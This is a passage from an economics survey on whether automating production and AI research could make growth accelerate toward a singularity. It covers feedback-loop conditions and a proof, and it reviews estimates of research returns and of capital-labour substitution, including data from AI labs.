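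As capital accumulates, f²/K shrinks towards zero and output approaches a ceiling of A·L/(1−f)², which further automation can raise. Automating half of the remaining human tasks quadruples the ceiling, because each task left to people gets twice as many workers and half as many of these tasks hold back the rest. Automation therefore acts like an improvement in labour. It also spreads the existing machines over more tasks, which in this model makes capital slightly less effective, contrary to what one might expect.

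Suppose inventors automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year and nothing else improves. The growth rate of output per worker then approaches 2% a year. Suppose also that people save 25% of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that a fully automated economy would produce one unit of output a year per unit of capital. Capital's share of income then starts near zero and levels off at 28%. Workers still earn more than 70% of income when machines do 99% of the tasks.

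This happens because automation raises capital's share by giving capital more tasks, while accumulation lowers it. As capital accumulates, the goods that machines make become cheap, and buyers who cannot easily replace one good with another spend a smaller part of their income on the cheap ones. For example, productivity in farming and manufacturing soared, and their shares of the economy fell. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Aghion and colleagues give computing as another example. The fastest machine of 2016 was about 100 billion times as fast as the one British codebreakers used in 1943, yet economic growth did not speed up.

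The rate of investment limits how much automation can speed up growth. In the example above, if inventors automated more than 10% of the remaining tasks each year, investment could not supply machines quickly enough. Capital would become the scarce input, its share of income would approach 100%, and growth would settle at 20% a year.

Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that assuming nothing else improves is also unrealistic. Machines got better at tasks they already did, as when farmers went from ploughs to tractors to combine harvesters. In a second simulation, A grows 2% a year and automation proceeds at exactly the pace that keeps capital's share constant for 150 years. Growth accelerates throughout, because f keeps rising and output in this case grows at the rate g_A + f·g_K, where g_K is the growth rate of capital. A third simulation alternates thirty years of automation with thirty years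 of none, while A grows 0.4% a year. At one point the simulated economy has a high capital share and slow growth, rather like the United States in recent years.

Automation is therefore compatible with steady growth and a stable capital share, but the model gives no strong reason to expect the combination. Like Romer's φ of 1, it depends on an exact condition: f must follow a particular path, and improvements in the machines generally disrupt it. Still, the model shows that a long record of automation without acceleration is weak evidence about what would happen if no human tasks remained.

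### Automating research alone

Research also consists of tasks, such as running experiments and solving equations. Aghion and colleagues first considered an economy in which machines help with research but output still depends only on labour and technology, Y = A·L.

If research tasks are complements, automating some of them once has the same effect as hiring more researchers once, which leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged as long as φ is below 1. Automating a constant fraction κ of the remaining tasks every year is like having a research workforce that never stops growing:

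g_A = r·(n + κ/(1−θ))

With φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, r is 2. If θ is 0.5, automating 0.5% of the remaining research tasks each year would sustain 2% growth in technology without any population growth, as long as there is enough capital for the newly automated tasks. If φ is −2 instead, r is one third, so technology, and with it output and capital, would grow a third as fast as the effective number of researchers. Capital would then grow too slowly to supply the automated research tasks, and without population growth progress would die out.

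Even complete automation of research has a modest long-run effect at that value of r. If population grows 1% a year, technology growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5%, by Trammell and Korinek's formula. Research can now use as many machines as the economy can afford, but the economy still needs workers to produce the output that pays for them. Progress could first speed up temporarily as investment poured into research. Growth could become hyperbolic through research alone only if r exceeded 1.

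### The loop from ideas to capital and back

Aghion and colleagues then let machines do some of the tasks in both production and research, with an elasticity of 1 in each:

Y = A^η·K^α·L^(1−α)

dA/dt = K^β·S^λ·A^φ

S is the number of researchers, which stays constant, as does the workforce L. By Zeira's reasoning, α and β rise as machines take over more tasks. Capital accumulates as before, at sY − δK. Output becomes infinite at a finite date if

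η·β > (1−α)·(1−φ)

The condition comes from tracing how technology and capital increase each other. If technology improves by 1%, output rises by η%, which pays for more capital, which raises output again, until capital has risen by η/(1−α)%. In turn, 1% more capital speeds up research, and technology improves by β/(1−φ)% before the greater difficulty of finding new ideas cancels the speedup.

Multiplying the two gives the gain from one trip round the loop:

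η/(1−α) × β/(1−φ)

If the gain is above 1, a 1% improvement in technology eventually causes a further improvement of more than 1%, and growth accelerates. If it is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate. If it is below 1, each further improvement is smaller than the last, and growth fades unless the number of people rises. The condition for a gain above 1 is the one from the first section, α + η·r > 1, with β/(1−φ) in place of r because only capital's part of research responds to output.

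### The proof

The argument about rounds suggests where the threshold lies, but it does not show that output becomes infinite at a finite date. To prove that, ignore depreciation for the moment and replace K and A with two new variables:

k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ)

The change removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Differentiating k gives (1−α)·K^(−α)·dK/dt, and the K^(−α) cancels the K^α in the production function. The same happens with A^φ in the research equation. What remains is

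dk/dt = c1·a^p, with p = η/(1−φ)

da/dt = c2·k^q, with q = β/(1−α)

where c1 and c2 are positive constants. Each variable now grows at a speed that depends only on the other, and p times q is the gain round the loop.

Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating both sides gives

c2·k^(q+1)/(q+1) = c1·a^(p+1)/(p+1) + a constant

Once a is large, the constant hardly matters, so k is roughly proportional to a^((p+1)/(q+1)). Putting this into the equation for a leaves a single variable:

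da/dt ≈ c·a^(1+ε), with ε = (pq − 1)/(q + 1)

This is the growth equation from the first section. It leads to a singularity exactly when ε is positive, or equivalently, when pq is greater than 1.

Depreciation subtracts a term proportional to k from the first equation. The feedback grows faster than k, so depreciation can delay the singularity but cannot prevent it. Technology in this model does not depreciate, so even if capital shrinks at first, ideas keep accumulating until investment exceeds depreciation.

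The published proof was different, and its last step was wrong, although the condition was right. Philip Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, recalls that he suspected a neater proof existed and used the question to test AI models. On December 13, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro answered it with the change of variables above. "I wish I'd come up with this myself back in 2017", Jones wrote. The model's proof differentiates the second equation again where the one here divides, but reaches the same relation.

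Trammell and Korinek's survey contains a longer proof that works with growth rates directly. Without depreciation, capital's growth rate g_K rises whenever η·g_A is larger than (1−α)·g_K, and technology's growth rate g_A rises whenever β·g_K is larger than (1−φ)·g_A. If both inequalities hold, multiplying them gives the condition. Most of the proof is spent ruling out paths on which one growth rate rises forever while the other falls. Trammell and Korinek show that both rates would have to approach fixed limits on such a path, which is possible only if the gain is exactly 1.

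### How much automation the condition requires

With η = 1, the condition becomes β/(1−α) > 1−φ. If φ is −2, close to the American estimate, and the capital exponents in production and research are both 0.4, the left side is 0.67 and the right side is 3, so the condition fails. If the two exponents rise together, the condition holds once they pass 0.75. To raise them to that level from one third, machines would have to take over about 63% of the work that people now do in each sector, weighted by its importance to output.

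The exponents α and β need not rise together. The table gives the value β must exceed for each value of α. β cannot rise above 1 if doubling all the inputs to research at most doubles the flow of discoveries.

| Capital's exponent in production (α) | φ = −2 | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 2 (out of reach) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 (out of reach) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
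| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

When ideas get harder to find as quickly as they seem to in the United States, automating production matters more than automating research. If α, the exponent on machines in production, is 0.9, super-exponential growth requires an exponent on machines of only 0.3 in research, but if α is one third, even fully automating research is not enough to produce it.

A φ of −2 describes research by people, and nobody knows whether it would also describe research by machines. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why research gets harder. One is that researchers have to learn more before they reach the frontier, which might be much less of a problem for an AI system that could absorb far more of the literature. The other is that the easy discoveries have already been made, which would still be true however capable the researchers were.

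The condition also doesn't determine how soon growth speeds up. Suppose both exponents are 0.8, φ is −2, depreciation is zero, and capital and technology are already growing in their long-run proportions. The gain round the loop is 1.33, but ε for output is only about 0.05, so growth that starts at 3% a year takes about 630 years to reach 30%. It takes 230 years if both exponents are 0.9, and 150 years if both sectors are fully automated.

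These times are long partly because growth starts at 3%. A large wave of automation would raise the growth rate straight away, as in Zeira's model, and the loop would then raise it further. If full automation first lifted growth to 10%, reaching 30% would take another 33 years. For people alive today, the size of that first jump therefore matters at least as much as whether the equations eventually reach infinity.

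### When the elasticity is not 1

Every result since the loop was introduced has assumed an elasticity of exactly 1 in both sectors. Davidson counts this as another exact value, though one with some empirical support. The results change sharply if the elasticity is above or below 1.

If σ is below 1, a sector that still needs people eventually behaves as if it used only people. If σ is above 1, or if machines can do everything in the sector, it behaves as if it used only machines.

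The table combines the possibilities for production and research, following Trammell and Korinek's analysis. Its entries are for the case where η and λ are 1, φ is −2, people save a constant share of output, and population and the number of researchers grow at the same steady rate. "Rising without bound" means that the growth rate keeps increasing but is finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion, and they call a finite-time singularity a Type II growth explosion.

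| σ in production | σ in research | Growth without land | Growth with land (capital exponents of 0.9 at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 1 | Steady | Steady |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | Steady, at a higher rate | Steady, at a higher rate |
| Above 1 | Below 1 | Rising without bound | Steady, at ten times the growth rate of technology |
| Above 1 | Above 1 | Infinite in finite time | Infinite in finite time |

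If the number of people is constant, growth fades away in every case marked "steady". The second row would also change if r were above 1, because automated research could then produce a singularity without automated production.

In the third row, machines reproduce themselves and people improve them. The growth rate rises roughly in proportion to A, which can increase very slowly. With population growing 1% a year and a φ of −2, technology improves by a third of a percent a year, so the growth rate takes about 200 years to double. With a constant number of researchers, A rises only with the cube root of time, and each doubling of the growth rate takes eight times as long as the one before. Automating production alone mainly causes an initial jump in the growth rate, and the later acceleration adds little for a long time.

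In the last row, without land, capital's exponent in production is effectively 1. The right-hand side of the condition is then zero, so the singularity occurs no matter how steeply research gets harder.

Land removes the acceleration in the third row but not in the fourth. With exponents of 0.9 in both sectors, β/(1−α) is 9, while 1−φ is 3. Preventing the singularity would require φ to be below −8. Trammell and Korinek point out that the model is then Kremer's with machines in place of people.

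Land's share would rise above 10%, however, if other inputs were poor substitutes for natural resources. With the same numbers, the loop no longer accelerates growth once the share passes 30%. Growth could accelerate for a long time before that happened, but the scarcity of natural resources would then slow it.

Most economists who model automated research assume that σ is below 1. Aghion and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that otherwise ordinary investment in research equipment would already be enough to make growth explode, at least if φ is above zero. Since growth did not explode, this is a good argument about past research technology, but it is much weaker for machines that could do what researchers do. Trammell and Korinek think the assumption also reflects a professional habit, since growth theorists usually look for models in which growth is constant.

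### Whether inventors would keep inventing

Research in these models continues whether or not it pays. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues describe an economy where it might stop paying. Each innovation has a first step that machines can do and a second that people have to do. A new product earns profits only until a better one replaces it. As machines speed up the first step, replacements arrive sooner, profits end sooner, and fewer people find it worthwhile to do the second step. In the extreme case, where innovations follow one another instantly, the reward for human research falls to zero and growth tapers off.

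This could slow a growth explosion led by private firms, but governments could prevent that by paying for the research directly. Inventors already capture only about 2% of the value they create, by William Nordhaus's estimate, and public money has long made up some of the difference. The model also applies only if humans keep doing the second step.

### Whether people would keep saving

The loop depends on people reinvesting part of their extra output. If they saved a smaller and smaller share as they became richer, the gain could fall below 1. With exponents of 0.9 and a φ of −2, this would require the saving rate to fall by at least a sixth of a percent for every 1% rise in output. A saving rate of 25% would have to fall below 12% by the time output had grown a hundredfold, and then keep falling. A one-off fall would delay the singularity but not prevent it.

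Economists usually model saving with an equation in which consumption grows at the rate

(return on saving − impatience) / μ

where μ measures how much people dislike having their consumption change over time. If μ is 2 and impatience is 1% a year, a return of 5% leads people to plan for consumption growth of 2% a year. A return of 21% leads them to plan for 10%. Trammell and Korinek's result on saving, from the previous section, follows from this equation. When machines do all the production and technology improves at a constant rate, the return on saving rises exponentially. For any fixed μ, consumption then has to grow double-exponentially, which it cannot do unless output does too. The only exception is a μ that keeps rising as people grow richer.

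That result covers growth that rises without bound, but it does not prove anything about the two-loop singularity, where technology also responds to capital. The same equation suggests a similar answer there. On a hyperbolic path, output per unit of capital and the return on saving both rise in proportion to the growth rate, so planned consumption grows as fast as output when the saving rate is constant. With exponents of 0.9, a φ of −2 and a μ of 2, that constant rate is about 39%, higher than most countries save now.

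Automation could also change total saving by moving income from one group to another. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff built a model in which this shift eventually makes everyone worse off. Young people save half their wages, and old people live off their investments and spend all of them. Better robots lower wages, so the young invest less, and the next generation has less capital to work with. Output rises for one period and is lower in every period after that.

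The outcome depends on the assumption that only wage earners save. But people who live mainly on income from capital currently save a larger share of their income than people who live on wages, so shifting income from workers to owners would probably raise saving and strengthen the loop.

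## Measuring returns to research and substitution, 2014 to 2026

Whether capital and technology can keep speeding each other up depends mainly on r, the returns to research, and σ, the elasticity of substitution. Estimates of r range from about 0.25 for the whole American economy to about 5 for computer chips. Most estimates of σ between capital and labour are below 1, but they are all based on machines that needed people to run them.

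### How economists estimate r

In Jones's model, technology eventually grows r times as fast as research input, so dividing technology's growth rate by that of research input gives r. If chip quality improves 37% a year while research input grows 7.4% a year, r is 37/7.4, or 5.

The division is accurate only when growth has settled at its long-run rate. In a young field, easy discoveries can make technology grow faster than its research input could sustain, so the division overstates r. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses a more careful method, which adds random shocks to the research equation and looks for the values of λ and φ that make the recorded history most probable.

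φ is much harder to estimate by itself. When technology and research input both grow steadily, any pair of λ and φ fits the data as long as r = λ/(1−φ) stays the same. An r of 0.32 implies a φ of −2.1 if λ is 1, −1.3 if λ is 0.75, and −0.25 if λ is 0.4. The φ of about −2 for the United States therefore depends on assuming that λ is 1, meaning that twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries.

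Other studies estimate φ and the exponent on researchers separately and get quite different values. Erdil and colleagues cite two meta-analyses by Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira, which found that a larger stock of ideas makes research only slightly harder, but that adding researchers increases output much less than proportionally. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) surveyed the literature and chose a φ of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.4 on researchers, which give an r of 0.8, more than twice the usual American figure.

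### The American economy and computer chips

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published in 2020. They measured research input by dividing spending on research by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. They measured progress in chips by the number of transistors that fit on one, which had grown about 35% a year since the early 1970s, doubling about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research input therefore grew nearly 7% a year, which makes r about 5. For the whole economy, they found an r of about 0.32.

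Part of this large difference comes from the choice of units. If twice as many transistors made a chip only 41% more useful, quality would grow half as fast as the transistor count and r would be 2.5. The definition of research input matters too. Alexey Guzey and others objected in 2021 that other reasonable definitions change the results, especially for chips. Bloom and colleagues knew of this problem and had dropped a plan to include the falling price of light, because they could not add up all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to it.

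Erdil and colleagues estimated r from the American data for 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew 1.41% a year and research input 5.15%, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 0.27. Their fuller method gives 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06, if one assumes that extra research speeds up progress. Without that assumption, the data barely constrain r. The two series rose so closely together that 66 years of observations are only about as informative as three for telling λ and φ apart. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that research input had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13).

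Few people believe that research has no effect, but the data alone give little support to the idea that more researchers caused the growth in productivity. The figure of 0.3 therefore relies on a prior belief that they did.

Productivity growth is also hard to measure, because it is whatever output growth remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. For China between 1978 and 2004, Barry Bosworth and Susan Collins found productivity growth of 3.6% a year, while another widely used dataset implies almost none. Economists disagree much less about the American figures, but an error of half a percentage point would still change r by about a third.

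### Software

AI research produces software, so returns to software research should be a better guide to the returns to AI research than returns for the whole economy. The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues measured research input as the number of tests per day. They measured output as the computation the program needs to play at a given strength, at 255 points between 2013 and 2024.

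Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4, but the fuller method gives 0.83. At that value, 23% growth in testing could sustain only 19% growth in efficiency, so most of the recorded progress came from improvements that were easier to find than later ones will be. Here the data do show that research input matters (p = 0.004), although developers may also have run more tests when they expected good results.

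| Field | r from dividing growth rates | r from the fuller method | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (AI that learns by trial and error) | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold) | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.2–3.1 |

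The last four rows are much weaker evidence than the first. For each of these fields, Erdil and colleagues had one average rate of improvement and a count of the people who had published on the subject, which is too little data to check whether the model fits. For SAT solvers, even the rate of improvement was a guess, based on a remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware and on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

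Still, four of the five central estimates are above 1, and all five are well above the figure for the whole economy. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses a default of 1.25 for software, with about a tenfold range of uncertainty. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that feedback from automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns. The central estimates reasonably support this, but the ranges for four of the five fields extend from below 1 to above it, and the field with the best data has the lowest estimate.

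### Research at AI companies

Ho and Whitfill (2025) extended the method to language models in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. When they used the number of published papers as research input, their central estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the ranges were wide.

But counting papers leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. In continuously compounded rates, spending on computing grew about 130% a year and staff about 85%. They gave computing a weight of 0.67, its approximate share of research spending, so research input grew 115% a year. Software efficiency, which rises when a model needs less computation to reach a given level of performance, improved about 110% a year. Dividing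 the growth in efficiency by the growth in research input gives an r of 0.96. With staff as the only input, the same data would give 1.3.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest estimate and also weights each input by its share of spending. This weighting is correct if companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, because each input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which 1% more of it raises research effort. The paper assumes that staff and computing for experiments both triple each year. It also uses an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, which gives an r of 1.

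The result depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. They list five, and each implies a different r if research input triples every year:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training, overall | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
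| All stages of development, newer estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The first two rows come from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms have improved much more for large models than for small ones. If better algorithms help only larger models, part of the measured progress came from adding computing power, and software research alone would achieve less than these values of r imply.

Correcting other errors would raise r. AI companies use ideas from universities, where staff and computing have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would therefore lower the measured growth of research input and raise r. But Ho and Whitfill note that academic ideas may matter less than they seem to, because many have never been shown to work at the scale of the largest models.

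The assumption of steady growth is also becoming harder to defend. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by AI agents writing code for its staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Research input is therefore probably growing much faster than it did in the data behind these estimates. Outsiders cannot calculate how much faster, because companies do not publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI agents.

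### Whether r would be the same for AI researchers

All these values of r describe research that people did. They might be too low for AI systems because the average ability of researchers may have fallen as research expanded. Ekerdt and Wu argue that people who join a growing research workforce may be less productive than those already in it, a difference that dividing spending by wages does not fully correct for. If average ability had fallen 1.5% a year in the American data, effective research input would have grown 3.65% a year instead of 5.15%, and r would be 0.39 instead of 0.27. Copies of an AI system are all equally able, so the higher value would apply to them.

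However, a lack of computing power could limit how much AI researchers speed up research, because adding them without more computing for experiments would increase only part of research input. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is 1 and researchers account for a third of spending, Ho and Whitfill's r falls from 0.96 to 0.32. They report that the same correction brings all their estimates below 1, including those from paper counts. If researchers and computing are poor substitutes, the reduction is larger and keeps growing as more AI researchers are added.

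There is also a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up research, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists have fitted Jones's equation to a research workforce that grew a few percent a year, but automation could multiply research input many times within a few years. Ho and Whitfill warn that the equation would then greatly overstate the speed of progress, because it sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

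The estimates also treat making AI systems better as equivalent to making more of them. It is unclear whether a system that is twice as capable is worth two researchers or a hundred, and unlimited copies of a weak model like OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) would be worth very little. Arguments about machine intelligence from I. J. Good onward mostly concern improvements in capability, for which there is hardly any data.

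 It could raise or lower r.

### Capital and labour

Economists estimate σ from how firms change their mix of capital and labour when relative prices change. Suppose wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines. If σ is 0.5, firms use about 5% more capital per worker, and capital's share of income falls. If σ is 1.25, they use about 12.5% more, and capital's share rises.

In 2014, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated σ at about 1.25 by comparing 59 countries between 1975 and 2012. Machines and other investment goods had become cheaper almost everywhere, and labour's share of income fell more in countries where the prices of these goods fell more, as expected if σ is above 1. Cheaper investment goods explained about half of the global fall in labour's share.

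In a 2021 paper, Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval instead estimated σ from data on individual American factories. They compared how much capital factories used in places with high and low wages. They then added the effect of customers switching between factories, because higher wages also shift sales towards factories that use more machines. For American manufacturing as a whole, they estimated σ at between 0.5 and 0.7. With σ that low, the build-up of capital raises labour's share, so it cannot explain why that share fell.

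Sebastian Gechert and co-authors (2022) examined 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. They attributed much of the average's size to publication bias, since researchers are less likely to report implausibly low or negative values. Comparisons between countries also tended to give higher values, as did methods that ignored how firms choose their capital. After correcting for all three, they put σ at about 0.3. Young (2025) puts it at 0.4 to 0.5. The value of 1.25 therefore looks like an outlier, and it comes from a comparison between countries, which tends to give higher values.

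These estimates are good evidence that σ has been below 1, but they don't establish its value for AI. A low σ reflects the work that past machines could not do, and it would change if machines could do that work. The studies also cover only fairly small changes in the mix of capital and labour, whereas AI could make machine labour many times cheaper than human labour.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, treats AI as a separate kind of capital with its own elasticity of substitution with labour. In that model, better AI raises wages unless the elasticity is well above standard estimates. But those estimates mostly describe older technology, so they give little reason to think that AI that could do whole jobs would raise wages.

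### Computing power and researchers

AI research is one of the few fields where economists can already look for substitution between computing and skilled people. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson studied 151 computer-vision models from papers published between 2012 and 2021. The models either named the main object in a picture (image classification) or located several objects in it (object detection). For each paper, they estimated how much computation the model used and how far it improved on earlier ones. To measure the research team's skill, they trained a neural network on 49,251 papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' records.

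They estimated the exponents on computing and on skill with and without a time trend. A cost-minimising team would spend a share of its budget on computing equal to computing's exponent divided by the sum of the two exponents.

| Data | Time trend | Exponent on computing | Exponent on skill | Computing's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | No | 0.11 | 0.25 | 31% |
| Image classification | Yes | 0.14 | 0.35 | 29% |
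| Object detection | No | 0.25 | 0.35 | 41% |
| Object detection | Yes | 0.25 | 0.32 | 44% |
| Both | No | 0.15 | 0.28 | 34% |
| Both | Yes | 0.18 | 0.30 | 37% |

The specifications give fairly similar results, and all the shares are higher than in most other American science and engineering, where equipment accounts for 3% to 20% of spending. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that if all research became as dependent on computing as computer vision, American productivity growth would rise from its long-run average of 1.2% a year to between 2.1% and 2.4%. The calculation assumes that other fields have as much usable data as computer vision.

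Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI devotes an even higher share of its research spending to computing, between 59% and 75%. The vision study may have understated the importance of computing because it counted the computation used for each published model but not for the failed experiments that preceded it. By one estimate, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

Besiroglu and colleagues also tested whether computing and skill are substitutes or complements, and found elasticities close to 1 in every specification. This result supports the Cobb-Douglas form for vision research up to 2021, but it doesn't show what would happen if researchers became a thousand times as plentiful while computing stayed the same.

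Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, using data from 2014 to 2024 on four leading AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Their estimate relies on changes in the relative price of the two. If a company responds to cheaper computing by spending a larger share of its budget on computing, the elasticity is above 1.

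They fitted two specifications, which give opposite answers. In the first, all computing power counts equally, and computing and researchers are substitutes. In the second, which allows for the possibility that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest models, computing and researchers are very strong complements.

The results differ because the largest models have grown quickly. The computation used to train them has risen four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. A company whose computing grew as fast as that stock could run more experiments of a fixed size each year, but fewer at the scale of the largest models.

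Which specification is more accurate depends on how often ideas that work in small models also work in large ones. Gundlach's finding that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large models supports the second, but its requirement that every experiment be near full size is probably too strict, because researchers test many ideas in small models before scaling them up. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

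### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus approached the question from the other end. Instead of estimating each parameter, he asked in 2021 what economic data should look like if information technology were about to make growth take off, and compared that with American records. His main tests were these:

| What should happen before a take-off | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Goods whose prices fall fastest take a growing share of spending | Mostly the reverse |
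| Productivity growth speeds up | It had not |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | It had not |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | It did, slowly |
| Computers, software and similar assets make up a growing share of capital | They did |

The first test is whether buyers readily switch to whatever gets cheaper. If they do, the fastest-improving industries come to dominate the economy and raise its growth rate, the opposite of Baumol's cost disease. The other four tests concern production. Even the two trends that pointed towards a take-off were so slow that Nordhaus placed it many decades away.

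If σ is constant, capital's share of income is the most informative of these tests. In the earlier simulation with a σ of 1.25, that share rose markedly decades before growth became explosive. But if people keep doing the tasks that limit output until machines can do all of them, capital's share could stay stable until shortly before growth took off. The tests are better at detecting a gradual approach to explosive growth than a sudden one.

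Nordhaus's data also end before the recent surge in AI. Yango cites an estimate by Anton Korinek and a co-author that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year. These figures imply that the price of a given amount of AI output fell by nearly 90% a year. Spending rose despite the fall in price, so AI currently passes the first test. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because spending on a new product normally rises while people are still discovering uses for it, and much of the money comes from investors betting on future demand.

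Productivity shows no comparable change. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years.

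## Feedback between software, chips and the economy, 2024 to 2026

Most estimates of r for software are close to 1 or above it. If AI systems took over software research and r were above 1, their progress would keep speeding up even without new chips. Chips and economic output would also respond, and models from 2025 and 2026 include those responses.

### Software research on a fixed stock of chips

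Suppose AI systems do all software research and the stock of chips, C, stays the same. Let S be the efficiency of the software, so that a 1% rise in S lets the same chips do the work of 1% more AI researchers. The number of AI researchers is then C·S, and Jones's research equation becomes

dS/dt = δ′·(C·S)^λ·S^φ = δ′·C^λ·S^(λ+φ)

Since C is constant, this is the growth equation from the first section, with

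ε = λ + φ − 1 = (1−φ)·(r − 1)

For φ below 1, ε is positive exactly when r is above 1, in which case growth is hyperbolic. Each 1% improvement in software adds 1% more researchers, who eventually improve software by a further r%. Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec used the same substitution decades ago, in models where AI labour makes computers improve faster.

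As before, the singularity comes after 1/(ε·g0), so its date depends on λ and φ separately as well as on r. Li and colleagues illustrate this with λ = 1.40 and φ = −0.01, from a working paper by Chan and co-authors, which give r = 1.39. If software efficiency starts out doubling every 4.5 months, the singularity comes after about 17 months. But economists usually take λ to be at most 1. With λ = 0.75 and the same r, the singularity comes after 31 months. With λ = 0.75 and r = 1.1, it comes after eight years.

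The wait can therefore be very long when r is just above 1. Li and colleagues treat r as uncertain, with a 74% chance that it exceeds 1. In the cases where it does, the median wait is 17 months, but 15% of the waits last more than five years and 7% more than ten. They present these numbers to illustrate the mathematics, not as a forecast.

They also calculate how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady progress. Their imaginary observer sees every improvement, knows the starting pace, and accepts a 5% chance of error either way. If each improvement raises efficiency by 1%, the observer needs about 130 of them, and about 60% of the expected time to the singularity remains. If each improvement doubles efficiency, about nine are enough, but by then less than a tenth of the time remains. Real observers know much less, so they would probably need longer.

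The condition r > 1 also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If AI researchers account for only a third of research input, r has to exceed 3, which is higher than nearly all central estimates for software. Forethought nevertheless argues that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, without additional computing power. This is possible at the higher estimates of r, but only if a shortage of computing power for experiments does not slow the research much.

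The loop also weakens if AI systems do other work. Diverting a constant share of them to safety research, for example, only delays the singularity. With Chan and co-authors' values, diverting half makes the wait 2.6 times as long. Li and colleagues calculate that growth would be ordinary exponential growth instead of a singularity only if the diverted share kept rising, to 47% when software is ten times as good as today and 85% when it is a thousand times as good.

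Ord points out that this model includes more AI labour but leaves out improvements in intelligence. Since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, he suggests treating the model as a lower bound on what might happen. But unlimited efficiency would not necessarily make today's kinds of AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance might stop improving where answers can't be checked this way.

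### Technologies that improve each other

The total computing power of the world's AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a semi-endogenous growth model in which progress in one field of research can speed up research in others.

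The simplest case has two technologies. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips eventually leads to a 0.4% improvement in software and a 0.8% improvement in chips. Neither technology could sustain its own progress, because each 1% improvement would lead to a further improvement of less than 1%. Together they can:

| Round | Improvement in software | Improvement in chips |
|---|---|---|
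| Start | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.40% | 0.80% |
| 2 | 0.48% | 0.96% |
| 3 | 0.58% | 1.15% |

After the first round, both improvements grow by a factor of 1.2 each round. The strengths of each technology's response to each of the others form a matrix, and each round of the loop multiplies the improvements by that matrix. Repeated multiplication normally brings the improvements into the same proportions, however the first improvement was divided between the technologies. From then on, each round multiplies all of them by one number, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. If it is above 1, each round adds more than the last and growth is hyperbolic, but if it is below 1, the effects of the first improvement die out.

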